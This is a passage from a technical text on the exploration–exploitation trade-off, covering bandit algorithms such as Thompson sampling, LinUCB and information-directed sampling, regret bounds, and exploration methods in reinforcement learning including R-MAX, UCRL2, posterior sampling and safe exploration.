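After the news site's unlucky start, A's draw beats B's about 18% of the time, so the site shows A to that share of visitors. It shows A more often as B's average falls towards 4%. An arm with clearly bad results gets fewer and fewer tries, without anyone setting an exploration rate.

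In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li (2011) simulated problems with 10 and 100 arms. Thompson sampling's regret grew at close to the Lai–Robbins rate and was lower than that of a UCB rule with a tighter bonus than UCB1's. Narrowing the posterior before drawing from it, which reduces exploration, often lowered the average regret at moderate horizons, but in some runs the regret was very large.

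UCB and Thompson sampling choose only actions that might be the best, so they can miss an action that is certainly not the best but would reveal which one is.

### Learning which action suits whom

A bandit problem in which the learner receives a context before each choice is a *contextual bandit*. LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues designed for Yahoo, assumes that an article's expected reward is a weighted sum of the visitor's features. Let x be the list of features. For each article, the site keeps a matrix Aₐ, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector bₐ, which starts at zero. The estimated weights are θ̂ₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ, and the site shows the article with the highest value of

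xᵀθ̂ₐ + α √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x).

After seeing reward r, LinUCB adds xxᵀ to Aₐ and r·x to bₐ for the article it showed. The parameter α sets how much the site explores. If the features only indicate which of several groups a visitor belongs to, the bonus is α/√(1 + n), where n is the number of times the site has shown the article to that group. An article shown 99 times to young readers and three times to older ones gets a bonus of α/10 for young readers and α/2 for older ones, so LinUCB explores it mainly with older readers.

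Li and colleagues tested LinUCB by *replay* on Yahoo's log of randomly chosen articles. Replay goes through the log one event at a time. If the algorithm picks the article that was shown, replay counts the result and the algorithm learns from it. Otherwise, replay skips the event. With 20 articles to choose from, about one event in 20 counts. The estimate of the algorithm's performance is unbiased if visits are independent and come from an unchanging distribution.

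In the deployment bucket, LinUCB's click rate was 1.795 times that of random choice, a gain of 12.5% over epsilon-greedy without features. A variant that shares some weights between articles gained 20% when the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data. A simpler method, which sorts visitors into five groups and runs a separate UCB rule in each, reached 1.781, so most of LinUCB's gain on the full data came from personalisation that this method could also provide. The results come from one run per algorithm on one week of data.

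LinUCB is still in commercial use. Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, describe how the retailer Target uses it to choose and order seven of 18 recommendation panels on product pages. In a live test of almost two weeks, LinUCB and a fixed order each received 15% of traffic. Click rates were 4.9% higher with LinUCB on the website and 2.4% higher in the app. Rath and colleagues call the differences statistically significant but give no error ranges. The test had no greedy learner for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from exploration rather than from replacing a fixed order with a personalised one.

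### When a greedy rule explores enough

A greedy rule can work if differences between visitors make it try every arm. Suppose a site has two articles, each with its own θ, and an article's expected rating is θ in the morning and −θ in the evening. A greedy site shows the article with the higher estimated θ in the morning and the other in the evening. Even if the estimates rank the two articles in the wrong order, both keep getting ratings, which correct the estimates.

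Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi made this precise for two arms with linear rewards. Their condition, *covariate diversity*, is that for every direction u, the matrix

E[xxᵀ · 1(xᵀu ≥ 0)]

has all its eigenvalues above some fixed positive number. A greedy rule splits visitors by the sign of xᵀ(θ̂_A − θ̂_B). The condition guarantees that, wherever the split falls, the visitors on each side vary enough in every feature for the learner to estimate all of an arm's weights. If, in addition, few visitors are nearly indifferent between the arms, greedy regret grows only logarithmically.

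The condition fails whenever the features include a constant, which lets one article be more popular than another with everybody. The greedy site can then rate B above A for every visitor and never show A again. The news models used by Li and colleagues and by Chapelle and Li both include a constant, so this theorem would not have justified a greedy rule for either.

Greedy rules sometimes do fairly well without such a guarantee. Chapelle and Li simulated display advertising with real visitors and advertisements but artificial clicks. A greedy rule had a regret of 5.0%, compared with 3.7% for the best version of Thompson sampling and 32% for random choice. Epsilon-greedy did no better, at 5.0% to 5.2%. They suggest that changing contexts may have caused some exploration, and that a random advertisement was usually so bad that the information was not worth the loss.

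### Fitting the rule to the task

Regret is the wrong measure in *best-arm identification*, where only the final choice matters, as when a company tests two designs in order to adopt one permanently. A rule with low regret can still be used to make that choice. If the learner picks one of its T rounds at random and adopts the arm it played then, the expected loss per later round is its regret divided by T. With a regret of 45 after 10,000 rounds, it would adopt the 0.5 arm 4.5% of the time. Playing each arm 500 times and adopting the one with the higher average picks the wrong arm less than 0.1% of the time, with a tenth of the data. The regret during this test is 50, which hardly matters if the result is used for much longer than the test lasts. With many arms, an even split wastes plays on arms that are clearly worse. *Top-two sampling* avoids this by repeating Thompson's draw until two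 different arms have ranked first, then playing one of those two at random. This also keeps the learner from spending nearly all its plays on the current favourite.

Delayed feedback is a good reason to prefer Thompson sampling. If the news site gets its click data in batches, UCB1 shows B to every visitor until the next batch arrives, while Thompson sampling gives A 18% of the traffic. Chapelle and Li simulated a million rounds with ten articles, replacing some with new ones along the way. When feedback came every 1,000 rounds instead of every round, UCB's regret rose from about 24,000 to 226,000 and Thompson sampling's from about 9,000 to 59,000. With feedback every 32 rounds, Thompson sampling's regret was almost unaffected.

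The rules above also assume that an arm's mean reward never changes. Suppose an arm's mean reward is 0.6 for 9,000 plays and then drops to 0.4. The average over all its plays takes another 9,000 plays to fall to 0.5, while an average over only the last 1,000 plays takes 500. Target's system similarly retrains every day on a moving window of recent data. A learner that discards old data must keep exploring, so its regret grows in proportion to time, which makes a constant ε less of a drawback.

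Some organisations can't accept a period of poor results while the learner explores. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) describes this as a barrier to replacing ordinary A/B tests, which assign visitors in fixed proportions, and proposes using data from past tests to predict whether a contextual bandit would do better. A *conservative bandit* instead keeps performance above a set minimum. Suppose the present design is known to give a reward of 0.5 a round and the company insists on at least 90% of that total at all times. The learner tries a new arm only if the total would still meet this minimum under the worst plausible reward for that arm. Otherwise it plays the present design. If a new arm might give no reward, the learner needs nine rounds of the present design before the first try. Later tries need fewer such rounds once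 the data rule out very low rewards, so the minimum slows learning most at the beginning.

### Signs of too little and too much exploration

In a simulation, the true means are known, so regret is easy to plot against the logarithm of time. Auer and colleagues found that too little exploration made this curve bend sharply upwards, because regret grew in proportion to time. Too much exploration produced a straight but steep line. Individual runs are worth checking as well as the average, since an underexploring learner may do well in most runs and get stuck in a few.

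A live site can't observe its regret, but it can compare click rates under different exploration settings. When Li and colleagues varied ε and α on one day of Yahoo's data, click rates in the learning bucket often rose and then fell as exploration increased. With too little exploration, the algorithms failed to find the good articles, and with too much they wasted visits on bad ones. The number of times the learner plays each arm gives another rough check. If one arm averages 0.6 and another 0.5 after 10,000 rounds, the Lai–Robbins formula suggests about 450 plays of the second. If the learner has played it only 20 times, it has probably dropped the arm too early, while 3,000 plays would be excessive.

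Estimates of regret from the learner's own data are less trustworthy. Rath and colleagues report that regret flattened after three days, but they calculated it from a model's predictions of what the other panels would have earned. If a model underrates a panel, this calculation includes no regret for leaving it out. A news site stuck on B, with A's average at 2%, would calculate its regret as zero.

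Randomizing a small share of traffic gives a more reliable check. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a LinUCB system for choosing among five push messages that kept 10% of its choices uniformly random, partly so that its designers could use the results to test alternatives. If the news site also randomized 10% of its choices, about 5,000 of every 100,000 visitors would see A at random and another 5,000 would see B. A would get around 300 clicks and B around 200, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

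## Choosing actions that are informative about other actions

Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound (UCB) rules select only actions that might be the best, so they never use an action known to be inferior to learn about the others. Russo and Van Roy show how much this can hurt performance with an example that they admit is contrived. One of K arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, and each arm is equally likely to be the good one. Another action, numbered 0, gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the good arm. This reward is never more than 1/2, so action 0 is never the best choice, but playing it once reveals θ.

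Thompson sampling never chooses action 0, and a UCB rule that uses what the learner knows ranks it below every arm that might still give a reward of 1. Both therefore try the arms one at a time. With 1,000 arms, they try 499.5 bad ones on average and lose 1 on each. A learner that starts with action 0 loses less than 1 in total. Even a greedy rule would start with action 0, because its expected reward is 0.0037, compared with 0.001 for each arm.

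In a second example, the learner divides a budget equally among as many of d projects as it likes. Exactly one project pays, and the reward is the share of the budget that went to it. This is a simple *sparse linear model*, in which the reward is a weighted sum of many features and nearly all the weights are zero. The best action is to give the whole budget to the paying project, so Thompson sampling and UCB fund one project at a time. With 1,024 projects, they may need 1,024 trials. A learner that funds half of the remaining candidates in each trial needs only log₂ 1,024 = 10 trials.

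In the first round, a halving test has the same expected reward as funding a single project. Funding one project has a 1/1,024 chance of yielding 1, while funding 512 has a 1/2 chance of yielding 1/512. Over the whole search, the expected regret is about 9 with halving and 511.5 when funding projects one at a time.

A shop that recommends several products at once can face the same problem. If the ideal page contains only products for the customer's type, Thompson sampling guesses one type and fills the page with products for it. With 100 types and five products per page, it may take 100 pages to find the right type. If customers reliably pick a product of their own type when they see one, showing products for five untried types on each page takes at most 20.

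### Measuring what an action reveals

To compare such tests, the learner needs a measure of its uncertainty about which action is best. Let P(a*) be the posterior probability that a* is the best action. The *entropy* of the best action is

H = −Σ P(a*) ln P(a*).

It is zero when the learner knows the best action, and ln K when K actions are equally likely to be the best. The *information gain* g(a) is the expected fall in H from playing action a and seeing the result y. It equals the *mutual information* between the best action and the next observation,

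g(a) = Σ P(a*, y) ln [P(a*, y) / (P(a*) P(y))],

where the sum runs over every possible best action and result. The gain is zero if the results of playing a have the same distribution whichever action is best. With 1,024 projects, H starts at 6.93. Funding half of them reduces it by 0.693, and funding one reduces it by 0.0077 on average.

Information gain can be positive even when an observation can't yet change the learner's choice. In the earlier example with a known arm that gives a reward of 1/2 and an unknown arm that is good with probability 0.2, one observation of the unknown arm has no value for the next decision, so the knowledge gradient policy never tries it. The same observation has an information gain of 0.085.

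The learner also has to consider what the information costs. Let Δ(a) be the expected regret from playing a in the current round. If the learner picks its action at random with probabilities π(a), its *information ratio* is

Ψ(π) = [Σ π(a)Δ(a)]² / Σ π(a)g(a).

The information ratio is the squared expected regret divided by the information gained about the best action. In the first round of the project example, it is 1.44 for halving and about 129 for Thompson sampling.

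### Information-directed sampling

*Information-directed sampling* (IDS) uses the probabilities π that make the information ratio as small as possible. If the learner considers finitely many possible worlds, each round has five steps:

1. Find the best action in each world, and add up the posterior probabilities of the worlds that share a best action. This gives P(a*).
2. Calculate Δ(a) for each action, which is the expected reward of a learner who knew the true world minus the expected reward of a.
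3. For each action, calculate the joint probability of every result and every best action, and from these the information gain. The joint probability of a* and y is the sum of p(θ) · P(y | θ, a) over the worlds θ in which a* is best. (The published pseudocode leaves out p(θ) here, which is a misprint.)
4. For each pair of actions, find the probability of choosing one over the other that gives the lowest ratio, and keep the best pair.
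5. Pick one of the two at random with those probabilities, play it, and update the posterior.

The known-arm example shows why IDS needs to randomise. The known arm has an expected regret of 0.05 and reveals nothing, so always playing it gives an infinite ratio. The unknown arm has an expected regret of 0.20 and an information gain of 0.085, so always playing it gives a ratio of 0.47. Playing the unknown arm a third of the time lowers the ratio to 0.35, the minimum. If p is the probability that the unknown arm is good, IDS plays it with probability p/(1 − 2p), or always once p reaches 1/3. After one failure, p falls to 0.077 and IDS plays the arm about 9% of the time. If the arm keeps failing, IDS plays it less often but never with probability zero, so the learner doesn't get stuck as it can under a deterministic rule based only on its current beliefs.

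The learner can always achieve the lowest ratio by mixing at most two actions. If we plot each action as a point by its regret and information gain, a random mix of actions lies at the weighted average of their points, so all possible mixes fill a polygon. The mix with the lowest ratio lies on the polygon's boundary, and the learner can reach any point on an edge by mixing the actions at its two ends. With ten actions, the learner therefore has to check only 45 pairs.

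### A bound on regret

The ratio leads to a short proof about regret over many rounds. Suppose it never exceeds some number λ. The expected regret in round t is then at most √(λgₜ), where gₜ is the information gain in that round. Since entropy can't fall below zero, all the gains together can't exceed the starting entropy H₁ in expectation. For a given total gain, a sum of square roots is largest when every round contributes equally, so

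expected regret ≤ √(λ · H₁ · T).

Russo and Van Roy prove that λ is at most half the number of actions when rewards vary by no more than 1. It is at most 1/2 if the learner sees the reward each action would have given, and at most d/2 if expected reward is linear in d features. The following figures assume that every action is equally likely to be the best.

| Problem | λ | Regret bound, T = 10,000 |
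|---|---|---|
| 10 actions, no known structure | 5 | 339 |
| 10 actions, all rewards visible | 0.5 | 107 |
| 1,000 actions, no known structure | 500 | 5,877 |
| 1,000 actions, linear in 5 features | 2.5 | 416 |

Prior knowledge also lowers the first bound. If one of ten actions has a 90% chance of being the best and the other nine split the remaining 10% equally, H₁ falls from 2.30 to 0.54 and the bound falls from 339 to 165.

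These bounds don't show that IDS is better than Thompson sampling. The values of λ come from an analysis of Thompson sampling and apply to IDS because, given the same beliefs, its ratio can't be higher than Thompson sampling's. The general bounds also don't account for special structure. For the 1,024 projects, the linear bound uses λ = 512, although the ratio under IDS never exceeds 1.44. With λ = 1.44, the bound over the ten rounds of the search is 10, close to the actual regret of 9.

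The other evidence for IDS comes from simulations. With ten independent arms, success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and 1,000 rounds, IDS had an average regret of 18.0, compared with 28.1 for Thompson sampling and 22.8 for Bayes UCB, which takes its confidence bounds from the posterior. This gain is surprisingly large, given that no arm reveals anything about another. In a similar test with normally distributed rewards, a variant of IDS had a lower average regret than Thompson sampling (58 against 69) but did worse in bad runs. Its regret was at least 158 in its worst 5% of runs, compared with 127 for Thompson sampling.

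### Information that doesn't matter for the decision

Rewarding the learner for reducing its uncertainty about the whole world can lead it to gather information it doesn't need, as another of Russo and Van Roy's examples shows. A shop can display any selection from n products, and the customer picks her favourite among those on display. Her favourite product overall is worth 1 to her, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, and the shop earns the value of whatever she picks. The shop doesn't know her ranking, but it doesn't need to, because displaying everything always earns 1.

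Suppose the shop instead maximises expected reward plus 0.2 times the information gained about her full ranking. With 1,000 products, displaying everything once reveals her favourite. Displaying everything again would earn 1 and reveal nothing new. Hiding the favourite would earn 1/2 and reveal the second favourite, for a score of 0.5 + 0.2 × ln 999 ≈ 1.88. The shop therefore prefers to hide the product she likes best. If it continues down her ranking, hiding one more product each round, the score stays above 1 for 852 rounds, and the shop gives up about 846 in total reward.

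IDS displays everything from the start because the best action is the same for every possible ranking. The entropy of the best action is therefore zero, and there is nothing worth learning. The entropy of the ranking is about 5,900. Russo and Van Roy prove a regret bound for a version of IDS that measures information about the whole world, which can be easier to calculate, but here that bound contains the entropy of the ranking.

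### The decision-estimation coefficient

IDS needs a prior. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, ask instead how well a learner can do in the worst case over a given set of models. A model M specifies the distribution M(a) of rewards and other observations for each action a. Let f_M(a) be the expected reward of a under M, a_M the best action under M, and M̄ the learner's current estimate of the true model. The *decision-estimation coefficient* is

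dec(M̄) = min over p, max over M, of E[f_M(a_M) − f_M(a) − c · D²(M(a), M̄(a))],

where the learner draws a from the distribution p. D² is the squared *Hellinger distance*, which measures how different two distributions are:

D²(P, Q) = Σ_y (√P(y) − √Q(y))².

It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same result. For two arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.01.

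One can read the formula as a game in which the learner commits to p and an opponent then picks the true model to make the learner's regret large. But the opponent incurs a penalty if the model produces observations that differ from those expected under the learner's estimate, because the learner would then discover its mistake. c (γ in the paper, where it isn't a discount factor) sets how much regret the learner will accept per unit of such evidence.

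Suppose all K arms are equally good under the estimate, and the opponent makes one of them better by δ. A learner that spreads its choices evenly loses about δ a round but plays the better arm one time in K, so the penalty is about cδ²/K. The opponent does best with δ = K/(2c), which gives a coefficient of about K/(4c). If the learner sees the rewards of all the arms every round, the penalty is K times as large, so the coefficient no longer depends on K. Like the information ratio, the coefficient measures how much the learner can learn about other actions by taking one.

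The distance compares whole distributions, so it can capture information that is lost in averages. Foster and colleagues describe a bandit in which the distant decimal places of the best arm's reward encode that arm's number. The average rewards hardly change, but a learner who reads the digits can stop searching as soon as it tries the best arm. Regret then grows at most with K, instead of with √(KT).

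Their algorithm, *Estimation-to-Decisions*, estimates the model from past data, finds the distribution p that solves the game for that estimate, draws an action from p, and repeats. By the definition of the coefficient, expected regret in each round is at most dec(M̄) plus c times the squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Total regret is therefore at most

T · (largest dec) + c · (total estimation error).

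For N candidate models, a good estimator keeps the total error to around ln N. With 10 arms, 10,000 rounds, 1,000 models and a coefficient of 10/c, the best c is about 120 and the bound is about 1,660, ignoring constant factors.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, regret on some model in the set must be at least about the smaller of dec · T and c, for whichever c makes this minimum largest. This is because a learner that rarely takes the actions that distinguish a rival model from its estimate will behave in much the same way when the rival is true, and so incur regret. In this lower bound, the coefficient covers only rivals whose best reward isn't much higher than the estimate's.

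Together, the bounds show which problems are learnable. For convex sets of models that are not too hard to estimate, and under mild conditions, a learner can achieve regret that grows as T raised to a power below 1 if the coefficient shrinks like some power of 1/c. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/c, no algorithm can achieve this. Later work removes the convexity requirement.

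The bounds are much less useful for predicting how much a particular learner will lose. The high-probability lower bound divides by a constant of nearly 200,000, and the upper bound includes the estimation error, which the lower bound omits. For linear bandits with d features, the lower bound grows as √(dT), but the best achievable regret grows as d√T, which is ten times larger when d is 100.

The two approaches are closely related. If the information ratio is at most λ, expected regret in a round that gains information g is at most √(λg), which is at most c·g + λ/(4c). So regret minus c times the information gained is at most λ/(4c), the same form as the coefficient for K arms. The main difference is that IDS counts only what the learner finds out about the best action, averaged over its prior, whereas the decision-estimation coefficient counts any evidence against the current estimate and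 assumes the worst model. The coefficient still handles the shop example correctly. Displaying everything has no regret under any model, so the coefficient is zero and Estimation-to-Decisions displays everything. But the algorithm's general regret guarantee depends on how hard the whole model is to estimate. Foster and colleagues prove that a bound based on the number of candidate best actions is possible, but their proof doesn't provide a usable algorithm.

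### What these methods cost

Calculating information gain takes time. In Russo and Van Roy's tests with 0-or-1 rewards, IDS took 0.011 seconds per decision with ten arms and 0.19 seconds with 70, while Thompson sampling took less than 0.00003 seconds in both cases. At 0.19 seconds per decision, a site making a million decisions a day would need more than 50 hours of computing time for each day's decisions. The code wasn't optimised and the work can be split across machines, but Thompson sampling is the more practical choice if arms reveal little about one another.

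One shortcut is to replace integrals over all possible worlds with averages over a sample drawn from the posterior. Another is to replace the information gain of an action with the variance of its expected reward across the possible best actions. The second satisfies the same general bounds as full IDS and is particularly convenient for linear problems. In the ten-arm test it did as well as full IDS, with a regret of 18.1.

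But the shortcut can miss the kind of information that IDS is meant to find. In the first example with 1,000 arms, action 0 reveals everything, but its rewards are mostly tiny, so their variance is 0.0004, compared with 0.001 for each ordinary arm. It therefore tries the arms one by one, as Thompson sampling does.

A wrong prior is a more serious problem. The simulations don't test for it because they draw the arms from the same prior that the learners use. In the known-arm example, suppose the unknown arm is in fact good. With a prior of 0.2, IDS waits two rounds on average before first trying it and loses 0.5. With a prior of 0.01, it waits 97 rounds and loses about 24, and with a prior of zero it never tries the arm.

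Mistakes about how actions are related can do more damage. If action 0 doesn't really identify the good arm, a learner that trusts it may become certain of the wrong arm after one play. Estimation-to-Decisions doesn't need a prior, but its guarantees assume that the true model is among the candidates. A designer who isn't sure how the actions are related should keep testing some of them directly.

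IDS also looks only one step ahead and ignores how many rounds are left. With one round to go and a prior of 0.2, it still plays the unknown arm a third of the time, although the information is useless by then. In Russo and Van Roy's test with normally distributed rewards, the knowledge gradient, which uses the horizon, had slightly lower regret than IDS over 10 rounds (9.2 against 9.8) but higher regret over 2,000 (80 against 68).

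Hirling and colleagues measured the cost of short-sightedness by comparing IDS with the exact best policy on problems with two coins and two possible worlds. They discount future rewards by γ and replace the information gain g with (1 − γ)H + γg. This makes IDS greedy when γ is close to zero, as it should be when only the first reward matters. They also add a parameter α between 0 and 1, so that the ratio becomes

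Δ^(1/α) / [(1 − γ)H + γg]^(1/α − 1).

Setting α = 1/2 gives the usual squared regret, α = 1 gives a greedy rule, and smaller values put more weight on information.

When tosses of the two coins are equally informative, IDS matches the best policy exactly, because both play the coin that looks better. When one coin is known to be fair, IDS explores too little. In the known-arm example with γ = 0.99, IDS with α = 1/2 stops playing the unknown arm once the probability that it is good falls below about 0.11. With α close to zero, IDS stops at about 0.065, and the best policy stops at about 0.028. Regret with α close to zero still grows only logarithmically with the effective horizon, as it does under the best policy.

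Putting more weight on information isn't always better. Across pairs of coins with different biases, Hirling and colleagues find that α close to zero usually beats α = 1/2 but explores too much for some pairs. The best α can also rise as the horizon gets longer. They compute the best α for small problems that can be solved exactly, and leave open how to predict it from the coins' biases and the discount factor.

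## Exploring when rewards lie many steps away

Bandit rules are designed for problems where each action's reward arrives immediately. They fail when a learner must get a whole series of actions right before it receives any reward. Consider a chain of 20 steps with two actions at each step. One action moves the learner forward, and the other ends the *episode* (one attempt from start to finish). The only reward, worth 1, comes after the 20th correct action. A learner that chooses at random reaches it about once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes. Until then, every reward is zero, so the learner has no reason to prefer either action.

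Epsilon-greedy does no better, since it also chooses at random when its estimates are all equal. It does far worse if each forward move carries a small penalty, because the greedy choice is then to end the episode. With ε = 0.1, the learner then moves forward only 5% of the time, and the probability of 20 forward moves in a row is about 10⁻²⁶. Even after the learner has solved the chain, it completes only 36% of its episodes if ε stays at 0.1.

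The failed episodes contain all the information the learner needs, because each one reveals the correct action at the step where it ended. A learner that repeats the actions it knows are correct, and guesses only at the first unfamiliar step, fails 10 times on average and at most 20.

Chains like this are a common test of exploration, but they can make neural networks look better at exploring than they are. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) points out that if the same action is correct everywhere, a network may generalise from the first few steps and solve the whole chain by accident. Randomly assigning the correct action for each step removes this shortcut.

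### Why exploration needs a plan

In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) give a version in which the learner has to give up some reward to find out what lies at the end. A boat starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Only a boat that goes right every time reaches and opens the chest in the bottom right corner, which is equally likely to hold a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. The moves to the right carry a total penalty of 0.01. The first trip to the chest therefore has an expected reward of −0.01, but it raises the expected reward of every later episode by 0.495, because half the time the learner finds a treasure that it can collect in each of them.

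A greedy learner stays away, since the chest is worth nothing on average and the trip costs something. So does a *myopic* learner, which also values the information from its next action. Once it knows which action means "right" in the first cell, taking that action teaches it nothing at that step. Both learners find the chest only if they happen to guess the whole route in their first episode. (The paper's text gives their learning time as about 2ᴺ episodes, but its table gives infinity, which is correct for this example.)

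Osband and colleagues call choosing an action because of what the learner will be able to find out later *deep exploration*. A learner that assumes the chest holds treasure until it sees otherwise explores deeply. It keeps heading right, learns the correct action in at least one more cell per episode, and knows the best policy within N episodes.

### Treating the unknown as good

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, turned this optimism into a general procedure. The learner keeps a model in which every action it hasn't tried often enough leads to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward for ever. It then repeats three steps:

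1. Compute the policy that would earn the most over the next T steps if the model were true.
2. Follow that policy and record the rewards and the states it leads to.
3. After enough tries of an action in a state, replace the imaginary outcome with the observed frequencies and plan again.

R-MAX never has to decide whether to explore. It soon learns something if its plan leads to unfamiliar actions, and if the plan avoids them even though its model overestimates their value, the plan must be close to the best possible. In the 20-step chain, where trying each action once is enough, R-MAX fails at most 20 times.

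Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, R-MAX gets close to the best possible average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, T, and the required accuracy. This bound grows far more slowly than 2ᴺ, but it is still enormous. With 20 states, T = 20, rewards of at most 1 and an error parameter of 0.1, the proof requires about 4 × 10¹² tries of every action in every state. Anyone using the method sets a much lower threshold and gives up the guarantee.

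*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) replaced the threshold with confidence ranges. Its algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a range of plausible values for the average reward and transition probabilities of each action in each state. It finds the environment within these ranges that has the highest achievable average reward per step, and follows the best policy for that environment. It plans again when the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled.

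Their bound depends on the *diameter* of the environment,

D = max over s ≠ s′, min over π, of E[steps from s to s′ under policy π].

This is the average travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the quickest policy. In the 20-step chain D is about 20, if we count the end of an episode as a move back to the start. With S states and A actions, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

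34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

Jaksch and colleagues also showed that any algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) in some environment of that size, once T is large enough. This bound grows with the diameter because recovering from a single bad step can take D steps.

With 20 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 30 and 95% confidence, the upper bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 120 billion steps have passed. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) uses narrower confidence ranges to get a bound that grows as √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. In the same example, if Γ is 2, this bound is about 17 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. These bounds are more useful for comparing how difficulty grows with problem size than for predicting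 how long a particular learner will take.

### Drawing one world for a whole episode

Posterior sampling extends Thompson's bandit rule to problems with many steps. At the start of each episode, the learner draws one complete environment from its posterior, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. Then it updates the posterior. Strens proposed this method in 2000, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo proved the first regret bound for it in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013).

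Keeping the same draw for the whole episode is important. In the grid with the chest, half of the drawn worlds contain a treasure, so a learner that already knows the route goes all the way to the chest in half of its episodes. If it drew a new world at every step instead, it would turn right only when the latest draw contained a treasure. With 20 rows, it would need 20 such draws in a row, which again has a probability of one in 1,048,576.

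The proof rests on a simple observation. Given the data so far, the true world M\* and the drawn world Mₖ have the same distribution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both on average. The expected regret of episode k therefore equals

E[reward of πₖ in Mₖ − reward of πₖ in M\*],

where πₖ is the policy that the learner follows. This is the gap between what the policy would earn in the imagined world and what it earns in the real one. A large gap means that the learner was wrong about states it actually visited, and its new data will correct the mistake.

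For K episodes of H steps each, the 2013 bound holds for any prior and grows as S√(AH³K), ignoring logarithms. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) reduced the factor of S to √S, but Goo and Hong (2026) note in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that this result required independent priors. They prove a bound that holds for any prior, with a main term that grows as √(SAH³K). No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case if the rules of the environment may differ from step to step within an episode. If the rules stay the same, the best possible rate is lower by a factor of √H.

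The new bound has a second term of about S²AH², which grows with K only through logarithms. For 20 states, two actions and 20 steps per episode, this term is the larger of the two for at least the first 320,000 episodes, so the result is mainly about long runs.

These are bounds on *Bayesian regret*, which is regret averaged over worlds drawn from the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the method may still do badly in particular hard environments, and that several variants add optimism to rule this out. The theory also assumes that the learner can draw exactly from its posterior. In simulations, though, posterior sampling clearly outperformed UCRL2. Osband and colleagues suggest in the 2013 paper that UCRL2 is too cautious because it allows for the worst plausible error in every state and action at once.

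### Planning over beliefs

Like Thompson sampling in bandit problems, posterior sampling never takes an action just to gather information. A learner using it would ignore a map showing which corridor leads to the reward and try the corridors one by one.

A *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* takes such actions into account. It treats the learner's beliefs as part of the state, as the exact solution to the bandit problem does. If s is the learner's situation and b its posterior, the value of being in that position is

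V(s, b) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′)],

where the sum runs over the next states s′, and b′ is the posterior after the learner has seen s′. The probability P(s′ | s, b, a) averages over all the worlds that the learner considers possible. A policy that solves this equation makes the best trade-off between reward and information for the given prior, including the value of information that becomes useful only many steps later.

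Solving it is rarely feasible. For each step of the 20-step chain, the learner knows that the first action is correct, knows that the second is, or doesn't know which is. That makes 3²⁰ possible beliefs and, with 20 positions, about 70 billion combinations of belief and position. Symmetry makes this problem easy, but most problems lack it.

Researchers have therefore looked for approximations. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) searches ahead from the current belief using sampled outcomes. *VariBASed* (2026) uses neural networks to approximate the beliefs, the environment and the policy. It describes the exact problem as still intractable in most interesting cases. An approximation can lose the advantage over posterior sampling if its search stops before the information would lead to higher reward.

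### When mistakes can't be undone

The guarantees for R-MAX and UCRL2 assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Brafman and Tennenholtz explain that if the wrong action in the first state leads permanently to a bad region, no learner without prior knowledge can be sure of choosing correctly, because it would have to try both actions and return in between. Their guarantee for R-MAX is therefore meaningful mainly when every state can be reached from every other. Jaksch and colleagues need a finite diameter for UCRL2 for the same reason. Posterior sampling with fixed episodes avoids the problem only because the environment is reset after each episode.

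A learner may not be able to tell whether a better region exists. Suppose it receives a reward of 1/2 per step in its current room, and pulling a lever may let it into another room where the reward is 1 per step. Each pull works with some unknown probability ε and means giving up one step's reward. After 1,000 failed pulls, ε could still be either zero or 1 in 10,000. Stopping early could therefore mean missing an extra 1/2 per step forever, while continuing may only lose more reward. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses an example with this structure to prove that, without prior knowledge, no learner that explores efficiently when the better room is reachable can achieve logarithmic regret when it isn't.

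Optimism is dangerous when some mistakes are permanent, because an optimistic learner tries everything it doesn't know. If each unfamiliar action has a 1% chance of wrecking a robot, the robot has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them. Safe exploration methods instead rule out an unfamiliar action until there is evidence that it is safe.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined a policy as safe if the learner, given its beliefs, could still return to where it started with at least a set probability. They showed that finding the best safe policy is computationally hard in general, and gave a faster method that stays safe but may explore less than safety allows. Other methods start from a policy known to be safe and move outwards in small steps, assuming that similar states carry similar risks.

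Every such method needs information from outside the learner's own trial and error, such as a simulator, a safe starting policy or a limit on how quickly risk can change, and its guarantee is only as good as that information. The standard of success also has to change, because a learner that must always be able to return will never collect the best reward if it lies behind a door that closes for good. It makes sense to measure that learner's regret against the best policy it could have reached safely.

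### Bonuses for neural networks

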